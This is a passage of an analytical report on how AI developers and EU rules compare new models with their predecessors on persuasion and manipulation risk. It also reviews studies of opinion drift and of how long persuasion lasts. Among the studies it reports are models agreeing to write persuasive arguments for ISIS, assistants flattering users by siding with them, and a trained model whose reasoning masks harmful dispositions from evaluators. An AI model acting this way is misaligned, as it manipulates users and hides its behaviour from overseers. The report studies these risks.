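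Improving a test is sensible, but the differences reported in successive model cards may then no longer share a unit, so they can't reliably be added to find the total change. It can also be unclear which model is the reference. The column heading compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, while a footnote to the tone score refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google DeepMind also ran each improved test on the same old model and published that score, readers could compare results across cards.

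Readers who want to know how Google tested a model may also have to go back through earlier models' cards. For its evaluation approach, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. Reusing a method is reasonable and makes results easier to compare, but tracing it becomes more inconvenient as releases become more frequent. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for three successive Flash versions dated between 21 July and 2 September 2026.

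### Which versions get a full test

With releases that close together, a developer won't run a trial on people for each one. The rule for skipping a trial also compares the new model with an earlier one, and it can allow drift even when the trials use a good baseline.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model normally gets a full assessment before its first outside release. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

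The company measures improvement against the last version that had a full assessment. This is safer than comparing each version with the one before, because small gains can add up over several updates. Suppose a gain of 2 points in persuasive effect would call for a new assessment, and each update adds half a point. The fourth update would reach that threshold when compared with the last assessed version, but no update would ever reach it when compared only with its immediate predecessor.

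This protection depends on the quality of the measurements behind it. To decide whether a version has changed enough, Google DeepMind considers its size, origins and performance on general benchmarks, among other things, and may add light versions of its safety tests. Changes to a model's conversational style could make it more persuasive while barely affecting its scores in mathematics or coding, so a company that relied on general benchmarks would not notice the difference.

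The framework's manipulation threshold uses a much more distant comparison. It refers to "additional expected harm", and a footnote defines "additional", for this and the other misuse thresholds, as relative to a baseline without generative AI. This is close to the initial inaction baseline, so a model can't pass just because the previous one was nearly as dangerous. However, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may also consider what competitors' public models can already do.

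Between full assessments, Google DeepMind relies on what it calls a safety buffer. It sets an alert threshold some way below the level of real concern, so that if a model stays under the threshold, its successors should not reach that level before the next scheduled test. This works if the company has correctly estimated how fast models improve. If progress is faster than expected, the framework allows the company to test more often or adjust the threshold.

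The company may also update the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if an investigation finds the risk acceptable and the danger line still distant. There is a sound argument for this, because an alert that keeps going off for harmless models is useless. But if a developer raised the threshold each time a model reached it, the threshold would keep rising along with the models.

Something similar has already happened with the risk of AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for this risk in 2025, although Google DeepMind later confirmed that it had not reached the critical level. The company then revised its framework, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new alert threshold, even though it did significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another. Google DeepMind says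 the new thresholds reflect real-world harm more accurately, and it kept its precautions in place. Both may be good decisions, but someone who saw only the table of results would think the newer model was further from danger.

Nobody yet knows whether the manipulation threshold will move in this way. Google DeepMind calls it exploratory and expects it may change substantially. The company's history of the framework lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026.

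### Tests without human participants

Trials on people are slow and expensive, and most other published tests of persuasion leave people out.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran the tests of willingness to persuade described earlier. It published its first results in 2025 in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, which describes Gemini 2.5 Pro writing empathetic and coercive arguments for joining the terrorist group ISIS when asked. That August, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus almost always agreed to argue for controversial claims and conspiracy theories. They refused more often when the topic was plainly harmful, but even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of those cases.

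When Kowal and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better and Gemini 3 Pro did worse. The Gemini result fits Google DeepMind's finding that manipulative cues increased between the same two Gemini models, although the two tests measure different things.

A refusal test has an advantage over both a comparison with the predecessor and an odds ratio, because its scale has a natural zero. A model that never tries to persuade anyone scores 0%, whichever model came before it. As long as the requests and the judging stay the same, anyone can compare a new version with its predecessor, a competitor or a model from years ago. However, the score measures only how willing a model is to persuade, not how persuasive it is.

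Elon Musk's company xAI also assesses manipulation, which its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists as one of three dual-use capabilities, along with weapons and cybersecurity. For earlier Grok models, xAI used a game called MakeMeSay, in which one AI tries to steer another into saying a secret word without the other working out the word. The share of games won is easy to compare between versions, but it depends on the opponent. If a developer replaced the opponent with a smarter model at each release, a steadily improving manipulator could keep the same score. Even with a fixed opponent, no known formula converts games won into changes in human opinion.

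OpenAI used to track persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Google DeepMind's rules. When it released GPT-4o in 2024, it compared the model's persuasive writing with articles written by people, a baseline that doesn't change when a new model is released. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories and said it would address the risk through its usage policies and by investigating misuse.

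### The European Union's safe reference models

Companies choose all of these comparisons themselves. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every company signing the code's safety chapter must assess.

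Appendix 2 of that chapter allows a company to do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Mainly, the company does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for the risk in question. It decides separately for each risk whether the model qualifies, so a model could qualify on manipulation risk but not on cyberattack risk.

A reference model has to meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published or have gone through the full process of risk assessment and mitigation. If it went through that process, the developer must also have judged the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design and behaviour. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to know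 enough about a model it built. Third, the developer must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

The exemption for older models is the most generous part. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, was on the market early enough to qualify. Unless OpenAI had grounds to think that model's manipulation risk was unacceptable, it could use the model as a reference without ever having put it through the Code's process. OpenAI would then have a good case for treating an equally persuasive successor as similarly safe. The exemption has the same weakness as a sum of step effects that leaves out the first model.

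The new model must also meet several conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause the harm. Its scores on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, which are quick and cheap to run, must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference between the two models, such as in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk. Where information is missing or measurements are noisy, the developer must leave a sufficiently wide safety margin.

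In principle, noise therefore counts against the developer, as in an equivalence test. The text does not specify how wide the margin must be.

The benchmark condition works less well for manipulation than for some other risks. A trial with 610 people takes time, so a developer would probably rely on automated measures such as the rate of manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues found that this rate doesn't reliably predict whether people change their minds, so a new model could match the reference on cues and still be more persuasive. A model could also produce more cues than the reference without being more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro would have had trouble qualifying against Gemini 2.5 Pro on this measure, although Google DeepMind's trial found no significant difference in their effects on people.

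The Code also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. How much drift this allows depends on whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one.

The requirement that a newer reference model must have completed the full process may prevent such chains, depending on how it is read. On a strict reading, a model that skipped outside evaluation has not completed the full process, so it can't serve as a reference. Ten successive models would then all have to stay within one minor increase of the same fully assessed model. On a looser reading, the exemption is part of the process, so a model that used it correctly has completed the process. The second model could then be the reference for the third, the third for the fourth, and ten minor increases could add up. The appendix doesn't expressly forbid this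 or require developers to keep a running total.

The strict reading seems to fit the purpose better, since the word "full" would otherwise add very little. Even so, once a somewhat more persuasive model has passed a full assessment, it becomes a legitimate reference, and the next minor increase is measured from it. The safeguard is then the developer's own standard for acceptable risk, provided that standard has stayed the same.

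In one respect the Code is stricter than the American rules for medical devices, which still let manufacturers cite some recalled devices as predicates. If a reference model loses its status, as can happen when a problem is discovered in it, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another suitable reference or treat the newer model as subject to the requirements it had avoided.

All of this concerns harmful manipulation, which is narrower than opinion impact. Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI Act and the Code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, and the Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that gradually moved a country towards one side of an ordinary political question by giving honest but slightly slanted answers might fall outside both. Even for manipulation in the Code's sense,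 a new model qualifies as long as it adds no material risk compared with its reference model, so a developer could replace one influential model with an equally influential one every year and qualify each time.

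## What is known about opinion change across model generations

Even if a company follows all of these rules, its models could be slowly moving public opinion or having no lasting effect on it. To find out which, researchers need to know which way the models lean, how strongly they move the people who talk to them, and whether and how public opinion has changed. They have published a good deal about the models but very little about changes in public opinion.

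### Whether the models' positions change

The Political Compass is an online questionnaire that places people on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. *“Turning right”?* reports more than 3,000 tests in which several versions of ChatGPT answered an adapted form of the questionnaire. Every version scored on the libertarian left, but newer versions scored significantly further to the right. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) reports a similar change across 4,000 answers from GPT models. The newer models were less left-leaning, though they still showed progressive tendencies.

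Other companies' models have drifted too. *Changing Tunes* asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions based on real changes in regulation, every week for 36 weeks. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) summarises the result as a small drift to the right, often at the time of a new release, along with more hedging.

All of these results point the same way, which is some evidence that changes between versions don't cancel out. But a model that has moved to the right may still pull public opinion leftward, only more slowly than its predecessor did, if it remains to the left of the public. To tell which way a model pushes opinion, an evaluator has to know where the public stands on the same questions, which a questionnaire given only to models can't show.

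*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found little change between model versions. Models answered the Political Compass while playing 200,000 different characters, and the study measured how much of the political map their answers covered. Size mattered more than version, with a large Llama 3.1 model covering 49% of the map and a small one about 35%. The study measured the range of views a model can imitate, so the views it gives when it isn't playing a character could still have changed between versions.

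Averages can also mislead when a model can decline to answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares xAI's Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. It used the same script about abortion for both, with simulated users of different political identities. With strongly liberal users, the average stance in Grok's answers went from 9.24 to 4.41 on the paper's scale. With moderately liberal users, the average was 5.05 both times, but the share of replies that gave an answer fell from 29% to 15%. Each of the four averages is based on 22 to 44 answers, so even the large change is weak evidence of a trend.

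Other studies have measured how much answers change, but not in which direction. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) covers 12 models and more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days. It converted each answer into a list of numbers and tracked its distance from a reference answer. According to Vasilyev, the study found both gradual drift and sudden jumps, and known updates explain only some of the jumps. *The Moving Target* tested three successive generations from each of four open-source model families on trustworthiness benchmarks. The average change from one generation to the next was well above what noise would produce. But that average ignores the sign of each change, so it can't distinguish a model family that swings back and forth from one that accumulates drift by moving steadily in one direction.

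Moral values may change between versions too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Naser (2026), who traced changes in moral values across the released editions of 14 models. Such a record could reveal cumulative drift if the changes had a consistent direction and were larger than the noise. Kaplan objects that neither this study nor similar ones state how small a change they could detect. Models give different answers when asked the same question again, so he recommends first comparing a model with itself. The closest he found to such a check in earlier work was a comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose answers to repeated questions differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively.

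In his own experiments, Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it would seek extra power for itself or comply with dangerous requests. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even after training in which three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If political leanings behave the same way, comparing an old model that doesn't reason with a new one that does could hide a real change.

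### What chatbots think of presidents

Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and Mistral to score 40 actions by the last four US administrations. The scores ran from −5 to +5 and rated each action's effect on the long-term flourishing of the US population. He used the same named models throughout, so the study did not compare successive releases.

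The scores were very stable. On average, the chatbots gave Obama's actions +2.65, Biden's +2.04, Trump's first-term actions −0.67 and his second-term actions −2.95. All five configurations ranked the administrations in that order. When two configurations judged the same action on the same day, they disagreed about whether it was good or bad only about 4% of the time. For most configurations, waiting 25 days changed the scores less than switching to another company's chatbot.

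Vasilyev points out that agreement doesn't make the judgments correct, because models trained on similar data may share errors. He also did not test whether users adopt the judgments. If they do, the case resembles the earlier example of five identical models, whose influence never showed up in a step effect.

Vasilyev also found three changes that happened without a new model name. When Mistral moved his account to a redesigned interface on 27 September, the chatbot's average absolute score fell from 3.2 to 2.5, and its scores came much closer to those of the other chatbots. For six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different knowledge cutoff date, wrote longer comments and judged a set of proposed reforms less contested. Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, then went back to normal, and Vasilyev doesn't know why.

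A developer that tests only at each named release could miss changes like these. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a single instruction can also create a slant. They reconstructed the "Explain this post" feature on the social network X, which uses Grok, and gave it posts about abortion. Grok provided supportive context more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline X had given the model.

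Even a model with a stable stance may express different opinions to different users. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. A second model played the user and either asked for the assistant's opinion or argued for one side over five turns. The typical assistant sided with whatever the user believed on 50% of topics when the user asked for an opinion, and on 79% when the user argued. Such an assistant might leave average opinion unchanged while making people on both sides more certain, so the spread of opinion could widen even if no version had a political lean of its own.

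### Whether newer models persuade better

Researchers who measure persuasive power usually tell the model which side to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2025 trial with 17 underlying models, the largest of which took more than 10,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

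Models could gradually become more persuasive without release tests detecting the change. If each new model used a quarter more computation than the last, it would be only 0.15 points more persuasive, far too little for an ordinary trial to detect. Ten such releases would add about 1.5 points.

But the trend was clear only among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained for conversation themselves, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). GPT-4.5, thought to be much larger than GPT-4o, moved people's opinions 10.5 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them 11.8. Grok 3, thought to be larger still, moved them about 9 points.

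Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves in conversation, seems to explain more of the difference. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. The same technique added only about 0.6 points to models that companies had already post-trained. Companies can change post-training at any release, so persuasiveness could fall as well as rise between versions.

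Other experiments suggest that models' effect on opinion has grown. An earlier study found no significant difference between the persuasive effects of Claude 3.5 and human-made political messages. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports two experiments with newer models and 19,145 people. In the August 2025 experiment, four models argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. They raised the share of people who agreed by about 20 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, while a human advocate's video raised it by 13.5 points.

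Comparing results across experiments is risky, though, because the choice of participants can change an effect by as much as a new generation of models might. The August experiment also covered the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the human video blank, so the researchers used the human result from the earlier study. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants reduced that result from 9.7 points to 5.9.

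The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chatbots argued against each person's existing view, whereas in August they had all argued for the same side. The difference between the August and November results therefore doesn't measure the gain from one generation to the next. Both experiments included Grok 4, which gives some indication of how much the new design mattered.

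*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, across 18,978 conversations. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, AI moved opinions by about 14 points in the first two experiments, and the debaters moved them by 8.3. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7 points.

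The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A release that only makes replies longer and denser could therefore make a model more persuasive without changing its political stance.

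The 14 points can't be read as a rise from the nearly 12 that GPT-4o achieved in 2025, because the newer trial covered only ten policies and all its models used the strategy that had worked best in the older one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer reasoning models are much more persuasive than previous generations, but in its tests models persuaded other models, so the result may not apply to people.

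Even a very persuasive model causes drift in average public opinion only when its arguments lean one way overall. If half its users ask it to argue for a policy and half ask it to argue against, the effects on the average could cancel out.

### How much of the effect lasts

For drift to accumulate, some of the effect also has to last. In the 2025 trial, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from their newer experiments, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. Among these people, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

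That is a large loss, but the change in opinion seems to fade more slowly after the first month. If 60% of what was left had disappeared every month, only about 0.1 points would have remained after five months, the shortest gap in the follow-up. In an earlier illustration, each monthly release shifted opinion by 1 point and the total levelled off at 1.7 because 60% of it faded every month. If 14% of each shift never faded, forty releases would instead leave 5.6 points of permanent change. Nobody has followed people for long enough to know whether the remainder is permanent, or whether a second conversation adds as much to it as the first.

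Effects on behaviour may disappear completely. In another of the 2026 experiments, people gave much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with AI than after one with a professional canvasser. When they had a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

Changes in feelings towards political opponents can fade even faster. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes with one of two bots. One discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy, and the other talked about cats and dogs. The first bot made people feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of this effect was gone a week later. The small effect that remained was strongest among the most extreme partisans.

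A few experiments found that AI's effect on people's views or attitudes did not fade over two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people discussed moral judgments with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. The difference between its effect and a neutral chatbot's was 0.107 on the researchers' index right after the conversation and 0.128 two weeks later. With so few people, the increase could easily be chance. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a larger experiment with 400 people. A guided conversation with AI made them more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the gain was the same after 14 days. This willingness is a general attitude rather than an opinion on a public question, and it may last longer because news and arguments don't constantly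 challenge it.

### Whether the public has moved

The trials measure the effect of one or a few conversations on volunteers, most of whom will already have encountered AI elsewhere. None of these studies measures how far public opinion has moved since AI assistants were introduced, or compares what people say or write now with records from before ChatGPT's release.

A trial that randomly assigned people to use an assistant normally for months, or not at all, would come much closer. The nearest example is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), which describes repeated sessions over four weeks. People judged whether pieces of information were true, first alone, then with a chatbot's help, then alone again on new items. The chatbot consistently corrected false beliefs, and its persuasive effect may have grown over time. But people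 did worse on the new items after each session with the chatbot, and their accuracy on those items fell by 7.7 percentage points per step over the weeks. The researchers think dependence on the AI or tiredness may explain part of the fall. The trial shows why repeated use needs its own measurements, but participants completed a set task rather than using an assistant as they normally would.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspected that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and so make those beliefs more alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, they looked for this effect in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and various versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They picked out the concepts in people's messages that concerned morality, politics or religion and calculated how varied these were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely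 unrelated).

Qiu and colleagues used the dates on which the site switched to a new version as a natural experiment. If something else, such as the news or a changing mix of users, was gradually making messages more alike, the trend should have continued smoothly through those dates. Instead, on their main measure, the trend in diversity bent downward at all three switches for which they had data.

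The evidence for this result is mixed. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, four of the five alternative measures showed no significant downward bend, and for one of those four the estimated bend was upward. Over the whole year, diversity on the main measure fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, after accounting for who they were and how they used the site, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't sure why the drops occur.

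If the bends are real and lasting, they would matter for cumulative drift, because the gap between the new trend and the old one would grow every week. But WildChat has no comparison group of people without AI, so each bend shows only how the trend under one GPT version differs from the trend under the one before. The measure also tracks which topics people raise, so two people who both ask about abortion count as similar even if they want opposite laws. A bend may also appear because a new version leads people to use the site for different things.

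Tsirtsis and colleagues compare a world with AI to one without, but only in a model. They measured the slant that nine language models added when rewriting people's arguments and posts on 13 contested topics. The original text is a good no-AI comparison for the edited one. However, they didn't measure readers' opinions or test whether the slant had changed between generations of models.

The effect on the population comes from an equation in which each person's opinion becomes, in each round, a weighted average of their starting opinion and the AI-edited opinions of the people they follow. Suppose everyone starts at 50 and would stay there without the AI. The AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 60, so a post at 50 reads as 51. If people give their starting opinion a weight of 10% and the posts 90%, everyone ends up at about 54.7. If they weight the two equally, everyone ends up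 at about 50.9. The same slant therefore shifts opinion much less when people are more stubborn.

In this simple version, the AI edits every post that anyone reads. The researchers relaxed that assumption when they simulated opinion changes on social networks built from real connections between people. The results show that a slant of the kind they measured could produce a large cumulative shift, but not that one has happened.

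This gap will be hard to fill retrospectively. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that chatbots' answers change often and leave little public record, so researchers usually can't recover what people would have read on a given day. They would have no way to find out how chatbots' past answers had affected voting. Carnegie recommends asking the models a wide range of questions every day or week and tracking the answers. That would preserve a record of the models' answers from now on, but measuring public opinion would still require surveys, including some of people who hadn't used the models.

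## Arguments for and against judging a model by its predecessor

Surveys of people who haven't used AI models would be expensive. If each new model barely changes public opinion compared with the one it replaces, a developer might reasonably ask whether it needs these surveys to measure the total change.

People who study catastrophic risks from AI, such as models helping someone make biological weapons, have a similar debate. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) separate two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies use the two inconsistently. They warn that a move towards post-AI baselines could let each model look safe enough while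 the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

The 2023 baseline in that example doesn't suit public opinion. The chatbots of 2023 may have been too weak to help anyone build a weapon, but people were already asking them about politics, so the baseline would leave out any effect the first ChatGPT models had on people's views.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, list four things a developer can compare its model with: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Each comparison gives the model's marginal risk, as opposed to its absolute risk, which is the total.

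A model's effect on public opinion is always a difference from some baseline. Even the cumulative shift is a difference from a world without AI assistants. For opinion, then, the debate over marginal and absolute risk is about how far back to set the baseline.

### New model or old model

The strongest argument for the prior-model baseline is that it fits the developer's decision on release day, which is whether to release the new model or keep the old one. Earlier models' past effects on public opinion are the same under either option. A sensible decision depends only on what differs between the options, so the developer should consider only the step effect.

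European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB ("globally at least as good"). As Williams and colleagues explain, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This keeps standards from slipping without anyone having to decide how safe transport ought to be.

The reasoning is valid, but a developer rarely has only two options. It can also train a slant out of the new model, rewrite the new model's instructions, or retire the old model early. In the example of the five identical models that each raised support for a policy by 1 point a year, the difference between the second model and the first is zero. Suppose the developer could also train a version without the slant by taking another month. Both models would raise support by 1 point a year more than that version, but comparing them only with each other leaves this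 out, even though the result of zero is correct.

A developer that does judge a model by its predecessor should at least report the difference in points. A model that is 10% more persuasive than its predecessor adds 0.1 points if the predecessor moved people by 1 point, and 1.2 points if it moved them by 12. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which generally favours marginal thresholds where AI worsens an existing risk, makes the same argument about deaths: a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

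### What rivals would do anyway

Developers also defend marginal reasoning by pointing to their competitors rather than to their own earlier models. Applied to opinion, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Rival companies offer models that influence people about as much.
- If one company toned its model down, people would get the same influence from a rival.
- A company answers only for the difference its own conduct makes.
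- So a company that stays level with its rivals has nothing to answer for.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors in this way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and it would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The clause covers only the risks OpenAI tracks, which by then no longer included persuasion. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

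The second premise is the weak one, at least for opinion. Williams and colleagues point out that for terrorism, the premise holds only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. For harm to ordinary users, such as bad health advice, the risk grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company adds to it.

Whether people would switch models to get more persuasive power depends on what they want. A propagandist will use whichever model offers the most. But someone who asks ChatGPT about a tax proposal isn't looking for an assistant that will change their mind. That person is unlikely to leave because the answers have become more balanced, so the realistic alternative to a slanted ChatGPT is a less slanted version of it.

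The third premise runs into a problem when developers' marginal shares of a risk are added up. In a discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter imagines three developers, each 80% likely to build an AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed has a 10% chance of having made its AI safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 0.992 × 0.9, or about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so each developer adds only 2.9 percentage points, given the other two. The commenter wanted to show that one developer's marginal share can be much less than a third of the total. But the three shares add up to less than 9 points, so about 80 points of the risk are not assigned to any developer.

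Companies' effects on average opinion usually add up. If five companies each raise support by 1 point, and their effects don't overlap, together they raise it by 5. Votes are different because they have a threshold. Suppose 49% of voters would have backed a measure without AI assistants, and each company adds 1 percentage point, so it passes with 54%. If any one company had had no effect, the measure would still have passed with 53%, so each can truthfully say that it didn't change the result, although together they did.

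Williams and colleagues describe a legal parallel. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine could have prevented the illness by taking precautions, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues say this is an analogy, not a full legal analysis. It also depends on each mine having failed in a duty to its workers. If five AI companies had only given voters accurate information, there would be no wrong to hold them liable for. The parallel can therefore rebut a company's excuse that its own contribution made no difference, but it can't show that the contribution was wrong.

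### The cleaner comparison

A more practical argument is that the old and new models both exist today, so a developer can randomly assign people to one or the other. The two groups will then differ only by chance and in the model they use. The world without assistants no longer exists, so anyone estimating what opinion would be in it has to guess. On this view, the comparison with the predecessor is a better basis for decisions because its result can be trusted, even though it answers a narrower question.

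*MARIA* (2025) argues that any AI system replacing an existing process should be judged against that process. Evaluators often can't find out how well either one performs, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to check or never become known. The practical solution is to estimate the difference in risk between the two rather than the absolute risk of each.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is certainly cleaner, but it does not always take fewer participants. In the earlier example, detecting a 1-point difference reliably took about 9,800 people per group, and small differences are the ones at issue here. Another problem is that, as *MARIA* notes, evidence is especially likely to be missing for old systems that people consider safe by convention. If nobody checked the old system, showing that a new one is no worse is very weak evidence that the new one is safe.

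Researchers can also at least partly estimate what the world would be like without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate a risk, such as that of a cyberattack, without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and specialists' judgment, and then estimate what language models add. Opinion researchers could use decades of polls for the same purpose.

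The method only partly carries over to public opinion. Polls from before ChatGPT become a poorer guide each year, because wars, recessions and elections would have changed opinion even without AI. Bringing back old technology also helps less than it does in weapons testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines one of its weapons thresholds by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. An evaluator can roughly recreate that world for a team of chemists by giving them 2023 tools, but taking away people's chatbots wouldn't remove the opinions they formed while using them.

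Any estimate of the cumulative shift will therefore be rough, but it can still be useful. If the estimate were 3 points, give or take 4, nobody could say whether assistants had moved opinion at all, though a shift of 15 points would be very unlikely.

### What is so special about old opinions?

One philosophical objection to a fixed reference is that the public wasn't right about everything in 2022. People's views then came from newspapers, social media, friends and a fair amount of misinformation. Since then, some people have learned things, partly from assistants, and society has changed in the ordinary way. Measured against a fixed reference, all of this counts as distance from the starting point. According to the objection, that distance can't measure damage because there is no reason to assume the starting point was correct.

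The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, makes a milder version of this argument about catastrophic risk. It objects to thresholds fixed at a historical date partly because real threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

Part of the objection applies only to the starting-state baseline, because a comparison with a world that never had assistants excludes ordinary social change. The critics are right, though, that this comparison still includes what people learn from assistants. Fortune (2025) mentions research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and those changes of mind would count towards the cumulative shift like any others.

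But opinion shifts caused by more accurate information would count towards a step effect too. If a new model explains the cost of a policy more accurately than the old one did, and support falls by 2 points, its step effect is −2. Opinion just before the latest release is no better a baseline than opinion in 2022. The objection is a good reason not to call every shift harmful, but it doesn't justify using the predecessor as the baseline.

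The largest difference between opinion and the risks that Alaga and Chen have in mind is that people don't agree on which changes in opinion are bad. Almost everyone agrees that more deaths from biological weapons would be worse, whatever the baseline, but many disagree about whether more support for a carbon tax would be.

Judging whether a change of opinion is legitimate requires knowing how it came about, as in the earlier distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. That test works for individual conversations, but it isn't enough to judge a change of opinion across a whole population.

 

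Suppose a thousand people each ask a different well-meaning friend about a policy, and each friend is off by about 5 points in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, and the average opinion is off by about 0.16 points. If all thousand ask the same assistant, and it is off by 5 points, the average is off by 5 points, even though the assistant may have been as honest as the friends.

### A total that nobody chose

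The main argument against relying on the predecessor is the ratchet problem. If nobody measures the total change across models, public opinion can end up somewhere that no developer, regulator or voter considered, let alone approved. The Frontier Model Forum calls the equivalent for catastrophic risk "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up.

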